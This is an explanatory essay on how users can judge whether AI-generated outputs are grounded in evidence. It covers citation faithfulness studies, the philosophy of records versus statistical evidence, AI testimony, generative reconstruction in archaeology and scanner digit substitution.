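# How users judge whether generated outputs are grounded in evidence

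## What it means for an output to be grounded in evidence

An output of a generative AI system is grounded in evidence when identifiable sources support its claims and the system drew its content from those sources. Generative systems produce text, images or transcripts in response to a request, and many people now ask them questions they once typed into a search engine. They answer with new sentences rather than existing pages that somebody wrote, and those sentences look much the same whether or not a document supports them.

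The news article *A surprisingly effective way to save the capercaillie* (Sutherland, Bamber and Lambin, 2025) describes an experiment to protect a large grouse, of which fewer than 500 remain in Scotland. Researchers left deer carrion in the forest during the nesting season so that predators would have an easier meal than eggs. To measure the effect, they laid out artificial nests containing hens' eggs. Pine martens, relatives of the weasel, robbed 53% of these nests where there was no carrion and 22% where there was.

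Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later had a language model summarise this article for an experiment on how people check generated answers. In one summary, feeding "reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%" and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the other, breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%. The second summary is deliberately wrong. The researchers instructed the model to give plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them by hand where their format or level of detail differed from the correct ones. Both summaries are a single sentence with a cause and some percentages, so a reader can tell which is correct only by checking the article.

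### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. To write, it picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. Later rounds of training shift the probabilities towards useful replies but don't change how the model generates text.

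The procedure for generating text doesn't separate facts the model learned in training from good guesses. For example, in the unfinished sentence "Feeding reduced nest predation from 53% to", a number below 53 has to come next, and a model can supply one even if its training text never included the study. If the text that the model is continuing includes the article, the article's figure, 22, becomes by far the most likely number. The reader sees a number in both cases. Generated content that reads as factual but is false, or isn't supported by the sources it should rest on, is usually called a hallucination.

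Sometimes a model answers from its training alone. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, calls this the parametric approach because the answer comes only from the model's parameters. The user has no source document to open, and if they ask for references, the model predicts those token by token, as it does the rest of the answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a simple version. They cut their documents into passages of about 100 tokens and used a word-matching formula to pick the five that best fitted each question. The model had to answer only from those five numbered passages, end every sentence with the number of one passage, and reply "I don't know" if the passages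 fell short. Other systems run new searches while they write, and some users paste the document in themselves, as Irons and colleagues in effect did with the capercaillie article. Passages in the prompt make text that agrees with them more probable, but the model can still draw on what it learnt in training, and its citations may not lead to a real source. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems, depending on the system, were dead and had no record in a web archive.

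A system can also generate an answer from the model's training, then search for documents that match the finished sentences and attach them as citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with generating the citations in the same pass as the text. A user who sees a bracketed number after each sentence usually cannot tell which method produced it.

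### Truth, support and reliance

A claim is true if it matches the facts. A source supports a claim if a person who reads the source in context would agree that it backs the claim. A claim relies on a source if the model produced the claim because of what the source contains. People treat these properties as one when they call an answer "well sourced", but in practice a claim can have some of them without the others.

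Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test whether a source supports a claim by putting "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. The claim must be complete before it can be tested. For example, "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until the rest of the conversation shows that "he" is George Harrison and that the age is his age when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) then supports the claim, although the reader has to do a subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately kept truth out of the test, so how far to believe the source is a separate judgement.

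It is harder to tell whether a model relied on the document it cites, because the output can be identical either way. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document. Or training may have already made "Berlin" almost certain, and the model then attached a document that happened to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

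The capercaillie research happens to supply a case of each property without the other two.

A claim in a summary can be true and still be a hallucination, because a summary should rest on the article it summarizes. *Evaluating diversionary feeding as a method to resolve conservation conflicts* (Bamber, Kortland and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the first half of the news article, found that feeding also reduced nest predation by badgers. The article doesn't mention badgers, so this finding would be a hallucination if the model added it to a summary from its training.

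A claim can be supported by its source and still be false, because the source may contain a mistake. Bamber, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) wrote in the introduction to *Empirical evidence that diversionary feeding increases productivity in ground-nesting birds* that their earlier experiment had shown an 83% reduction in pine marten predation on artificial nests. In that experiment, published in 2024, the predicted probability of such predation fell from 52% to 22%, a reduction of about 58%. The 82.5% figure was the increase in nest survival. If a model repeats the 83% and cites the 2025 paper, its citation fully supports a false claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale in papers written by AI research agents. There are thousands of logged results, many with the same value for different quantities, so the hard part of checking is establishing which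 result a number refers to.

The deliberately wrong summary is an example of reliance alone. The model had the whole article in its prompt and took from it the species, the feeding and the kind of result to report, but it made up the percentages.

| Claim | How it arose | Source to check | True? | Does the source support it? | Did the model draw it from the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding cut marten predation on artificial nests from 53% to 22% | Model summarised the article | News article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
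| The same claim | Model wrote from training; citation added later | News article | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feeding also cut nest predation by badgers | Model wrote from training | News article | Yes | No | No |
| Feeding cut marten predation by 83% | Model wrote from training; citation added later | 2025 paper | No | Yes | No |
| Breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70% | Model had the article and an instruction to be wrong | News article | No | No | Yes |
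| *Can a user check this from the screen?* | | | *Not from the source alone* | *Yes, by opening the source* | *No* |

The middle three rows are hypothetical outputs based on real findings. The last row matters most for what follows. A user can tell from the answer alone only that it names a source. They can check whether the source supports the answer by clicking through and reading some of it. Checking whether the answer is true requires evidence from outside the source, in this case the researchers' records of what happened to 720 artificial nests, and establishing reliance requires an experiment. The article's figure of 53% is one percentage point higher than the study's 52%.

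One way to test whether a summary is grounded in an article is to change the article and request the summary again. If 22% in the article is replaced with 31%, a grounded summary should now give 31%. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, tried source changes of this kind on their own system in five cases and got the altered value every time. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and they report it as a partial observation.

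Wallat and colleagues left the supporting document unchanged and pasted a few words of the model's answer into a document that did not support it. If the citation moves to the altered document, the model is matching words rather than evidence. They tested Command R+, a 2024 model that its developer trained specifically for retrieval. Among the cases in which the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random, and 57% of the time when the system had judged the document relevant but had not cited it.

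Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control in which they left out the planted words. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a fourth set with passages from the wider web.

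The gap between 57% and 15% is hard to interpret because the two teams used different models, planted different words and counted different cases. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions was unfaithful, which seems a little strong. Their test measures how often a planted phrase can move a citation away from the passage that supports the claim, so it is only indirect evidence about citations in answers nobody has tampered with. It does establish that a model can attach citations based on surface wording.

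When a cited source supports a claim, whether the model relied on that source matters little to a reader who opens and understands it, because that reader now has the evidence. It matters more to someone who takes the citation as an account of where the answer came from and reads no further. Wallat and colleagues focus on law and medicine, where the documents are difficult enough that checking support takes expertise. A method can also produce well-supported citations without trying to show what the model relied on. Saxena and colleagues had two expert annotators score answers from eight methods, nearly all built on the same small Llama model. The annotators found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of the answers that got their citations in a second pass, and in 69% of those where the model cited as it wrote.

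### Judging support claim by claim

An answer is rarely supported or unsupported as a whole. The accurate summary of the capercaillie article makes two claims, one about predation and one about chicks, and each has to be checked against the source separately. The predation claim is looser than it first appears, because the article's 53% and 22% are the rates at which pine martens robbed artificial nests, whereas the summary refers only to "nest predation". In Bamber and colleagues' 2024 study, losses to all predators were about 65% without feeding and 37% with it. Most readers with the article open would probably accept the summary, though a strict reader would call it partially supported.

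Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that evaluators still use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they stand beside. Liu and colleagues count each sentence as one statement, and they want a source for every sentence about the outside world, even an obvious one. A citation can give full, partial or no support. A partial one earns credit only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. So

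citation precision = (F + P) / N

where F is the number of citations that give full support, P the number of partial ones that earn credit, and N the number of citations in the answer.

Suppose a system answers a question about the capercaillie in four sentences:

1. "Feeding cut pine marten predation on artificial nests from 53% to 22%." It cites the news article, which supports all of it.
2. "Hens in fed areas had more chicks, and badgers robbed fewer artificial nests." It cites the article, which supports the first half, and the 2024 study, which supports the second.
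3. "Predator sightings fell by 70%." It cites the article, which contains nothing of the kind.
4. "Fewer than 500 capercaillie remain in Scotland." It cites nothing.

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. One of the four citations fully supports its sentence alone, and two do so together, so precision is 75%. The last sentence lowers recall even though the article would have supported it, because a reader can't tell where to look.

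Either measure is easy to inflate by itself. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, though its precision would be very low, and it could get perfect precision by citing a source for only one safe sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore also combine the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure. For the four sentences above, it is 60%. Because recall is scored by the sentence, a sentence with one sound claim and one invented claim gets the same zero as a sentence that is entirely invented. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that a sentence can hold several claims and left finer division to later work.

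Human judges are slow, so evaluators often check support with a second model, one trained to predict whether one text implies another. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) describes one such program, ALCE. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains that ALCE joins all the sources a sentence cites and tests whether together they support it, then removes one source at a time to find citations that contribute nothing. ALCE's results matched those of human annotators 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The second model could not recognise partial support, so ALCE marked a fair number of useful citations as irrelevant.

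Neither measure checks whether the sources are accurate, so the false claim that feeding cut marten predation by 83%, with a citation to the 2025 paper, would score 100% on both.

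## How a record differs from a statistical inference

A reader who doubts the 83% has to go past the 2025 paper to the earlier experiment, and finally to the researchers' notes on what happened at each artificial nest. Those notes are records because their content was determined by particular events, as is the content of a photograph, a logged measurement or the minutes of a meeting. A statistical inference is a conclusion about one case drawn from regularities in many others. A language model can produce a sentence that reads like a report of a record but is based only on a statistical inference.

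### How an event fixes a record

Suppose a motion-triggered camera beside an artificial nest photographs a pine marten taking an egg. If a badger had come instead, the photograph would have shown a badger. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, meaning that one thing would have been different if the other had been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but learning how the camera works or testing it on other animals can provide good reason to think the dependence holds.

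If a great-grandmother who frowned at the camera had smiled instead, her photograph would have come out differently. A realistic portrait might have looked different too, but only because the painter saw the smile and chose to paint it. The photograph's link to the scene does not depend on anyone noticing the smile or intending to show it, and the philosopher Gregory Currie calls this link a "natural dependence". This is why a photograph can show a stranger in the background whom the photographer never noticed. The philosopher Kendall Walton used this kind of reasoning in 1984 to argue that people who look at photographs of their dead relatives literally see those relatives. *Photographs Are Not Transparent* argues against his conclusion, and few readers need to accept it to find the reasoning useful.

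Many records depend on a person's perception and judgment. The minutes of a meeting, for example, contain what the secretary heard and thought worth writing down. They are still records, because a competent secretary would have written something else if the vote had gone the other way. But each person who relays or writes down the information is another point at which the record can stop depending on what happened.

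A record also depends on some features of its subject and not others. A black-and-white photograph of the marten depends on the animal's shape but hardly at all on the colour of its fur. The philosopher Catharine Abell points out that a badly focused photograph may lack the evidential value photographs usually have, and that a painting by Vermeer may help us notice more about a scene than a photograph would. So knowing that something is a record isn't enough to tell us how much anyone can learn from it.

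A forester without a camera might find another artificial nest robbed in a wood where nobody has put out carrion. In the 2024 capercaillie study, predators robbed about 65% of the nests in unfed areas, and pine martens alone robbed about 52%. If the new nest is like those nests, the chance that a marten robbed it is about 52/65, or 80%, so a marten is the sensible guess. But the estimate would still be 80% if a badger had robbed the nest, because it uses no evidence from this particular robbery.

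If a user asks a language model with the study in its prompt what robbed the nest, the model will probably answer "a pine marten" and will probably be right, but the user may never see the 80% figure.

### Why a high probability may not be evidence about this case

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a figure like the forester's is evidence about the individual case at all. Their standard example comes from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). At a rodeo, 1,000 people are in the seats, and everyone agrees that only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can testify whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. In Cohen's later version, the management picks its defendant at random from the seats.

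Only 499 of the 1,000 people in the seats paid, so the probability that A did not pay is .501. A civil claim need only be more likely true than not, so the organisers seem entitled to A's admission money. Cohen found this manifestly unjust. The same argument works against everyone else in the seats, so the organisers could collect admission money from all 1,000 people while conceding that 499 had already paid. The headcount applies equally to those who paid and those who didn't, so it can't help a court tell them apart.

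Cohen blamed the use of mathematical probability. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so a court that thinks in those terms divides a fixed amount of merit between the two sides, and a side wins with .501 against .499. Cohen wanted courts to weigh the strength of each side's case instead. These strengths need not add up to a fixed total, so both sides can have a weak case. He quotes a Massachusetts judge who reasoned similarly in 1940 that the fact that coloured cars of the current year outnumber black ones does not warrant a finding that an undescribed car was coloured.

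In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, Schauer (2021) objects that the rodeo case misdescribes how courts work. A court starts from a specified act, such as one person climbing the fence at one moment, and asks whether the defendant did it. Absent other evidence, the probability that A made that particular entry is 1 in 1,000. The .501 is the probability that A made one of the 501 entries, and courts do not try people for that. Schauer compares this to a man boasting in a bar that he committed one of the city's ten recent burglaries but refusing to say which. Schauer is probably right about legal procedure, and this may explain some of the unease about the rodeo. But as Schauer acknowledges, the puzzle remains when there is only one event and everyone agrees on what it was.

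Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) gives such a case, adapted from a real lawsuit about a bus. Mrs. Smith is driving home at night when a taxi weaves towards her. She swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs. She saw that the other vehicle was a cab but didn't see its colour. Two companies operate in town, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs out that night. The probability that a red cab caused the crash is .6, which is more than a civil court requires, yet most people feel uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay.

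Thomson suspects that people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute, which she calls individualized evidence. It can take several forms. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the fact that it was red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a party that evening and it became a drunken brawl, that would help explain why a red cab caused the crash. And if a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on, with a driver who seemed drunk, the driver's drunkenness would explain both accidents. The forester could find evidence of each kind: a photograph of a marten at the nest, a marten's den a few metres away, or fresh marten droppings beside the broken shells. A single visit would explain both the droppings and the loss of the eggs.

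Statistics can be individualized evidence. Thomson describes a man who claims that an organisation refused him a job because of his race, and who produces statistics showing that the racial composition of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. These statistics are individualized evidence because an intention to discriminate would explain both them and the refusal. The share of red cabs isn't individualized evidence about the crash, because neither explains the other.

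Thomson argues that a causal connection can matter even if it does not raise the probability, because it can guarantee that a belief is true instead of leaving that to luck. Suppose Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. He concludes that Bert will lose, and Bert does. Alfred was right to think this 95% likely, but he did not know it, and he would not have known it even if there had been a million tickets. Alice has better grounds for thinking that Bertha will lose another lottery, because she knows that the seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. The torn stub guarantees that Alice's belief is true, whereas Thomson calls Alfred "just lucky" if his turns out true. Similarly, a jury that convicts a man of murder because he fired 95 of the 100 pellets that might have killed the victim has good reason to think him guilty, but it is a matter of luck whether it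 has convicted the killer.

Later writers gave an explanation closer to the test for records. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) considers a witness who identifies a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company and is right about such things roughly 70% of the time. Courts accept her testimony but are reluctant to base a finding on the company's share of the buses. The paper explains this difference in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had done the damage, the witness would probably have said so, whereas Blue Bus's share of the traffic would have been the same. *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) argues that statistical evidence is inferior because it lacks this sensitivity, even when the probabilities are equal.

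Neither the causal nor the sensitivity account is secure as a theory of what courts should do. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both, and argues that each implausibly rules out the possibility of a wrongful conviction for which nobody is at fault. That objection has some force against talk of guarantees, since a careful court can convict an innocent person on honest testimony. But readers of generated text don't need a theory of verdicts, because it is enough for them to ask whether what they see would have been different if the event had been different.

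### What an oddity can reveal

Someone who has only the 80% can never discover that a badger robbed this particular nest. A photograph can reveal it, and so can a smudged footprint. Historians depend on this property of records, and it leads to an argument about generated outputs:

1. The content of a record depends on the event that it records.
2. The content of a generated output depends on the model's training data and the prompt.
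3. So an oddity in a record can reveal something about the event, while an oddity in a generated output reveals something about the model.

The sociologist Skarpelis (2026), in *From Archives to Algorithms*, makes a version of this argument, building on the historian Carlo Ginzburg. Ginzburg studied Inquisition trials, whose records reflect the inquisitors' questions far more clearly than the defendants' beliefs. Historians can't produce new evidence about such trials, so they must work with what survives. Ginzburg looked for places where the inquisitors lost control of the record, such as a contradiction, a hesitation or a word that the two sides used differently. There, as Skarpelis puts it, another culture could "leak out" of the document, though the inquisitors had not meant to preserve that culture.

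Skarpelis applies the method to a trial in the early 1940s, when the Nazi party sought to expel the racial psychologist Ludwig Ferdinand Clauss for employing a Jewish colleague, Margarete Landé. Clauss pleaded ignorance, as one would expect, but he also argued that Landé was uniquely qualified to study "Semites" because she lived in both the Jewish and the non-Jewish world and so had insights that "Aryan" researchers could not have. This was a strange argument to make to a Nazi tribunal, since official doctrine held that Jews had nothing to contribute to science. Skarpelis takes the strangeness as evidence of a dispute over method within Nazi racial science that the regime would not have admitted openly.

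If a language model writes the transcript of an imaginary trial of the same kind, it may well include a hesitation or a contradiction, because it has learnt to imitate real transcripts, which contain them. But no defendant hesitated, so a historian can't use the hesitation to work out what a defendant was hiding. Skarpelis holds that anomalies in such text point to the limits of the model, the make-up of its training data or a failure in its training.

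Skarpelis calls the plausibility of synthetic outputs "operational, rather than referential", meaning that it depends on how well the outputs do a job rather than on whether they match something in the world. Developers of face recognition, for example, sometimes add artificial faces to their training data because the real photographs include too few people from some groups. They judge the artificial faces by whether the system then recognises real members of those groups more often, so a face can meet this standard without depicting a real person.

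Skarpelis accepts the long-standing statistical practice of filling gaps in surveys with estimated values, because statisticians state their assumptions about how the estimates relate to the people surveyed. With generative systems, she argues, nobody can specify or test that relation. This is too sweeping as a general claim, because a developer can hide part of a known object or document and check what the system puts in its place. It is more convincing for the uses that concern her most, in which researchers have a model stand in for people they cannot interview and so have no answers to check it against. For these uses, she suggests openly treating the outputs as useful fictions, somewhat like the simplified "ideal types" that the sociologist Max Weber compared with real cases.

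### How far the argument holds

Records are selective, and the people who make and keep them have interests. The Inquisition's files record what inquisitors asked about, and a camera at a nest misses whatever passes behind it. This weakens the first premise less than it might seem, because a biased record still depends in some respects on the event it records, and a reader who knows the bias can work out which ones. Clauss wanted to keep his place in the party, so the file is good evidence that he made the argument about Landé but much weaker evidence that he believed it.

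An oddity in a record can also come from how someone made it. A pale patch on the photograph may be a smear on the lens, and a strange word in the minutes may be the secretary's mistake. Forgery is worse, because a forged record depends on what the forger wanted. Convincing fakes also make it harder to trust genuine recordings, a problem the philosopher Regina Rini has written about. This is why the third line of the argument is only that an oddity in a record *can* reveal the event.

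A good inference can be more reliable than a bad record. Suppose that the forester's assistant glimpsed an animal leaving the nest at dusk and reports a badger. The assistant is right about such sightings 70% of the time, whichever animal it is, and only martens and badgers live in the wood. Before the report, the chance of a marten was 80%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance after the report:

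P(marten, given the report of a badger) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The best guess is still a marten, so anyone who believed the assistant would be wrong more often than someone who ignored the report and went by the study. Thomson concedes that eyewitness testimony, a model case of individualized evidence, can be less reliable than statistics. But the report did lower the probability of a marten from 80% to 63%, and only because the assistant would have been more likely to say "marten" if there had been one. A second independent sighting of a badger would lower the probability to about 42%, whereas recalculating the regional average would not change it.

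The second premise is true, but it omits the fact that training data contain an enormous number of traces, which are surviving effects of events from which people can infer what happened. When a model answers that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, its answer depends on its training data, which depend on chronicles, which depend on the battle. If the armies had met in 1067, the books would give 1067, and the model almost certainly would too. The answer therefore passes the same counterfactual test as a photograph, though through a much longer chain of causes.

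A path of this kind can also run through the prompt. Ozturk and Aydiner tested whether the output depended on the document by altering a source, and their system's answer changed to match. If the document in turn depends on the event, the output does too. A sentence can therefore depend on the evidence even though a model generated it, provided that a path leads from this event to this claim. Thousands of paths lead from the battle, but none lead from the robbed nest, because nobody saw the robbery and no text about it exists. Cases between these two are harder to judge, such as when only one or two documents in the training data mentioned a fact. The model may have retained the fact or may have substituted something typical, and its wording will often be the same either way.

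An oddity in generated text may reveal something about the model, or it may reveal a document that the model used. If a generated summary gives the rate of marten predation without feeding as 53% rather than the study's 52%, the model probably drew on the news article or something derived from it. A summary with the mistaken 83% probably derives from the 2025 paper. Scholars who edit ancient texts similarly use shared copying errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. The inference is weaker with a language model, which could arrive at 53 by chance, and it identifies a source rather than an event. Still, it shows that the third line of the argument is too strict.

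### AlphaPot and synthetic evidence

Archaeology most directly challenges a sharp division between records and inferences, because researchers there use generative systems to complete broken objects. Pablo Navarro and colleagues trained a system called IberianVoxel on three-dimensional scans of ancient Iberian pottery. One part generates pots, another classifies pots as generated or real, and the two are trained against each other. Archaeologists judged that the system produced a correct Iberian style from a fragment, and they rated the reconstructions between good and very good. They were judging plausibility, since a reconstruction can be Iberian in style and still differ from the pot that the fragment came from.

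In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn imagine a more powerful successor, AlphaPot. Its developers train it on a very large set of images and scans of pottery in all states of decay. They physically break some pots, or delete parts of the scans, and have the system predict how the whole pot looked. It does this accurately for test pots outside its training data. Archaeologists then scan a damaged pot, A. Nobody has found its missing pieces, which would probably settle where it came from or what it was for. AlphaPot produces a reconstruction, R, that is plausible and detailed enough for an expert to tell from it when and where A was made.

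Khosrowi and Finn don't think there is a difference in kind between R being evidence about A and R being a hypothesis that still needs evidence. Which one it is depends on the context, mainly on how much support R already has. If R is an unsupported guess, it may give archaeologists a reason to look for more fragments. If it already has good support, they can use it to argue for something else, for instance that two communities traded with each other.

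On a common definition, anything that raises the probability of a claim is evidence for it. R would easily meet this definition, so Khosrowi and Finn set a harder standard. They ask whether R could be comparable to evidence that archaeologists already use, such as a similar pot found intact in the same layer of the same site, or an expert's considered judgement.

A more cautious answer draws on a debate about computer simulations. Sceptics say that a climate simulation only works out what its equations and starting measurements imply, so its results are predictions, which themselves need evidence. The philosopher Wendy Parker takes the middle position that a simulation result can be higher-order evidence, which is evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. A person can learn something new from it if they have no access to that other evidence or lack the background knowledge to see what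 it implies.

R fits this description well. A curator may never have seen AlphaPot's thousands of scans, or may have seen them all without noticing how the curve of a pot's shoulder is related to the width of its mouth. If the system has done well in tests, the curator can learn from R that the scans contain evidence for a certain shape. On this view, an output can be worth relying on even though it adds nothing to what the scans already implied, just as a reliable index is useful even though it adds nothing to the book.

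Khosrowi and Finn then explore a bolder claim, that R can be *synthetic evidence*, which is new in a stronger sense. People who build a climate simulation write known physical equations into it, but nobody has equations for the "grammar" of Iberian pottery, so AlphaPot's training has to find the regularities as well as apply them. Whether those regularities were already in the scans depends, they argue, on what a pattern is. If a pattern is just a set of facts spread across many pots, it was there before anyone looked. But some philosophers hold that a pattern exists only once somebody has sorted the objects into kinds, described their features in the abstract and worked out how those features go together. If that is right, training can bring a pattern into existence, and R is new evidence to anyone who could not have found the pattern in the same scans. Khosrowi and Finn add that this does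 not require the system to have a mind.

The cautious claim seems right for a system that has passed the tests imagined here. The bolder claim is harder to accept because it rests on a disputed view of patterns, and its example of a person who cannot extract a regularity from the scans is not very different from Parker's example of a person who lacks the background knowledge to interpret them. More importantly, finding a new pattern among other pots does not provide new contact with pot A. An archaeologist who wants to know about A needs to know whether R would have been different if A had been different.

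The answer can vary from one part of the pot to another, and Thomson's account helps to show why. The potter's design shaped both the surviving shoulder and the missing rim. If the potter had wanted a wider mouth, the shoulder would probably have flared more, and AlphaPot would have drawn a wider rim. The design is a common cause, like the drunk driver who had two accidents, so the reconstructed rim rests on individualized evidence about A. Now suppose the surviving pieces hold no clue to the number of handles, and that of 1,000 test pots, 950 had one handle and 50 had two. A system that always draws one handle will be right for 95% of them. Like Alfred's lottery belief, the handle it draws for A is very probably right, but it would be the same whatever A was like. The finished model shows the rim and the handle in equally fine detail.

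Khosrowi and Finn list features that could make such systems worth taking seriously, though they say that only well-engineered systems will have them. Two of these features would help with the handle. Outputs are samples from a range of possibilities, so the system can offer alternatives instead of a single pot. Many systems also give nearly the same output for the same input, so researchers can change a fragment, or add more examples of a rare type to the training data, and see how the reconstruction changes. If changing the shoulder also moves the rim, they have learnt that the rim depends on the shoulder. Other features on the list can become faults. A system that is free from existing theory can find regularities that archaeologists would have overlooked, but it can also rely on misleading ones that any archaeologist would have ruled out.

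For now, their argument covers only the historical sciences. They also warn of low-effort, worthless research, including the use of language models to speak for people of the past. AlphaPot's developers could measure its errors on pots whose shape they knew. Someone who asks a general chatbot a question seldom has an error rate for that kind of question, so even the cautious claim needs more support for a chatbot than for AlphaPot.

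### Whether a model's answer is testimony

An expert's judgement, the other standard that Khosrowi and Finn consider, combines a good inference with a personal assurance. An archaeologist who tells a museum that a pot had two handles is also giving her word for it. According to Thomson, saying "I know" invites the listener to rely on the claim, and the speaker ought to be more sure of her grounds the more the listener stands to lose. If you put cold chicken in the icebox this morning, you can say it is there when a mistake would only mean a wasted walk to the kitchen. If a mistake would be terrible, you should get up and look. Alfred fails to meet this standard if he tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose", and so persuades him to throw away his tickets. Bert can complain even if he loses, because Alfred had only a probability that Bert already knew.

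Philosophers use "testimony" to mean someone telling others that something is so. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three reasons why standard theories deny that machines can testify. A machine does not intend to inform anyone, nobody can hold it responsible for errors, and it can fail to work but cannot betray trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that passengers can learn departure times from them. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer.

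Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. It covers outputs that an AI system generated without a person directly composing or sending them, that state or imply a claim, and that seem to the listener much like human statements. Intentions and responsibility stay with the people and organisations behind the system. This describes chatbots well, but Freiman leaves open how responsibility divides among the many people involved. That matters because a listener who relies on testimony relies partly on someone being answerable for it.

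The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* explains what readers lose when no person stands behind a claim. People who make a claim stake some reputation on it, so others can keep track of how often they are right, question them, and trace the claim to its source. In one example, Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. These look like independent accusations until someone asks and learns that both rely on Eve. Generated text makes this tracing difficult, because a statement repeated on a hundred web pages may come from one person's mistake.

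A user can also question a chatbot, but its answer is another generated text. The citation experiments described earlier suggest that a model can supply a supporting reference that had nothing to do with how it arrived at the claim. An explanation it gives on request could have the same defect.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, starts instead from what users do. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections, cite them and get annoyed when they are evasive, which is how people treat an informant rather than a mere source of data, such as a thermometer. Petruzella is mainly concerned with what AI systems say about their own inner states, which people tend to dismiss without consideration, and argues that users should treat outputs as testimony on every subject or on none. The evidence comes from introspection and the design of the products, and Petruzella does not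 present it as social science. It does not show that anyone vouches for the answer. But if Petruzella is right about users, they bring to generated text the expectations they have of a speaker, including that a speaker who didn't know would say so.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, call generated outputs "testimony-like" and ask what would justify relying on them if the system has no beliefs. They propose three conditions beyond accuracy, but do not test whether any system meets them. The system should make the limits of its competence clear when the user needs to know them. The user should be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer, which takes more than a list of citations. And the system should not dismiss what users and affected communities know from their own experience. For the robbed nest, an acceptable answer would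 give a pine marten as the most likely culprit, at about 80%, name the study behind that figure, and add that the study has no information about this nest. It would also take account of the assistant's sighting of a badger.

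## Outputs that mix recorded and generated content

AlphaPot based the rim of its reconstruction on the broken pot but generated the handle independently of it. Scans, transcripts and answers drawn from an archive can also mix recorded and generated content. Users need to know which parts depend on what was recorded, and whether anything on the screen would reveal the parts that don't.

### Scanners that replaced digits

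Office scanners were producing such mixtures well before language models were common. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (David Kriesel, 2013) describes a construction plan copied on a Xerox WorkCentre in July 2013. The copy gave the area of one room as about 22 square metres and that of the much larger room next to it as 14. The digits were sharp and neatly aligned, but some were wrong. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, and someone noticed only because such tables usually list figures in ascending order.

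The errors came from the way the machines compressed images, not from text recognition, which Kriesel had switched off. The software cut each page image into small patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, and used one patch from each group in place of the others. If it grouped a small 6 with the 8s, it replaced the 6 with a perfect 8. JBIG2, the image format of these files, also allows a lossless method, which stores the difference between each original patch and its replacement. Xerox's machines seem to have skipped that step.

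Every mark on such a copy came from real ink on the page. The false 8 is an accurate image of an 8 from elsewhere on the sheet, but it doesn't depend on the digit in its own position, since a 6 there gave the same copy as an 8 would have. The software treated that digit as a typical member of its group and discarded the ways it differed from the others, which were the only information about that particular digit.

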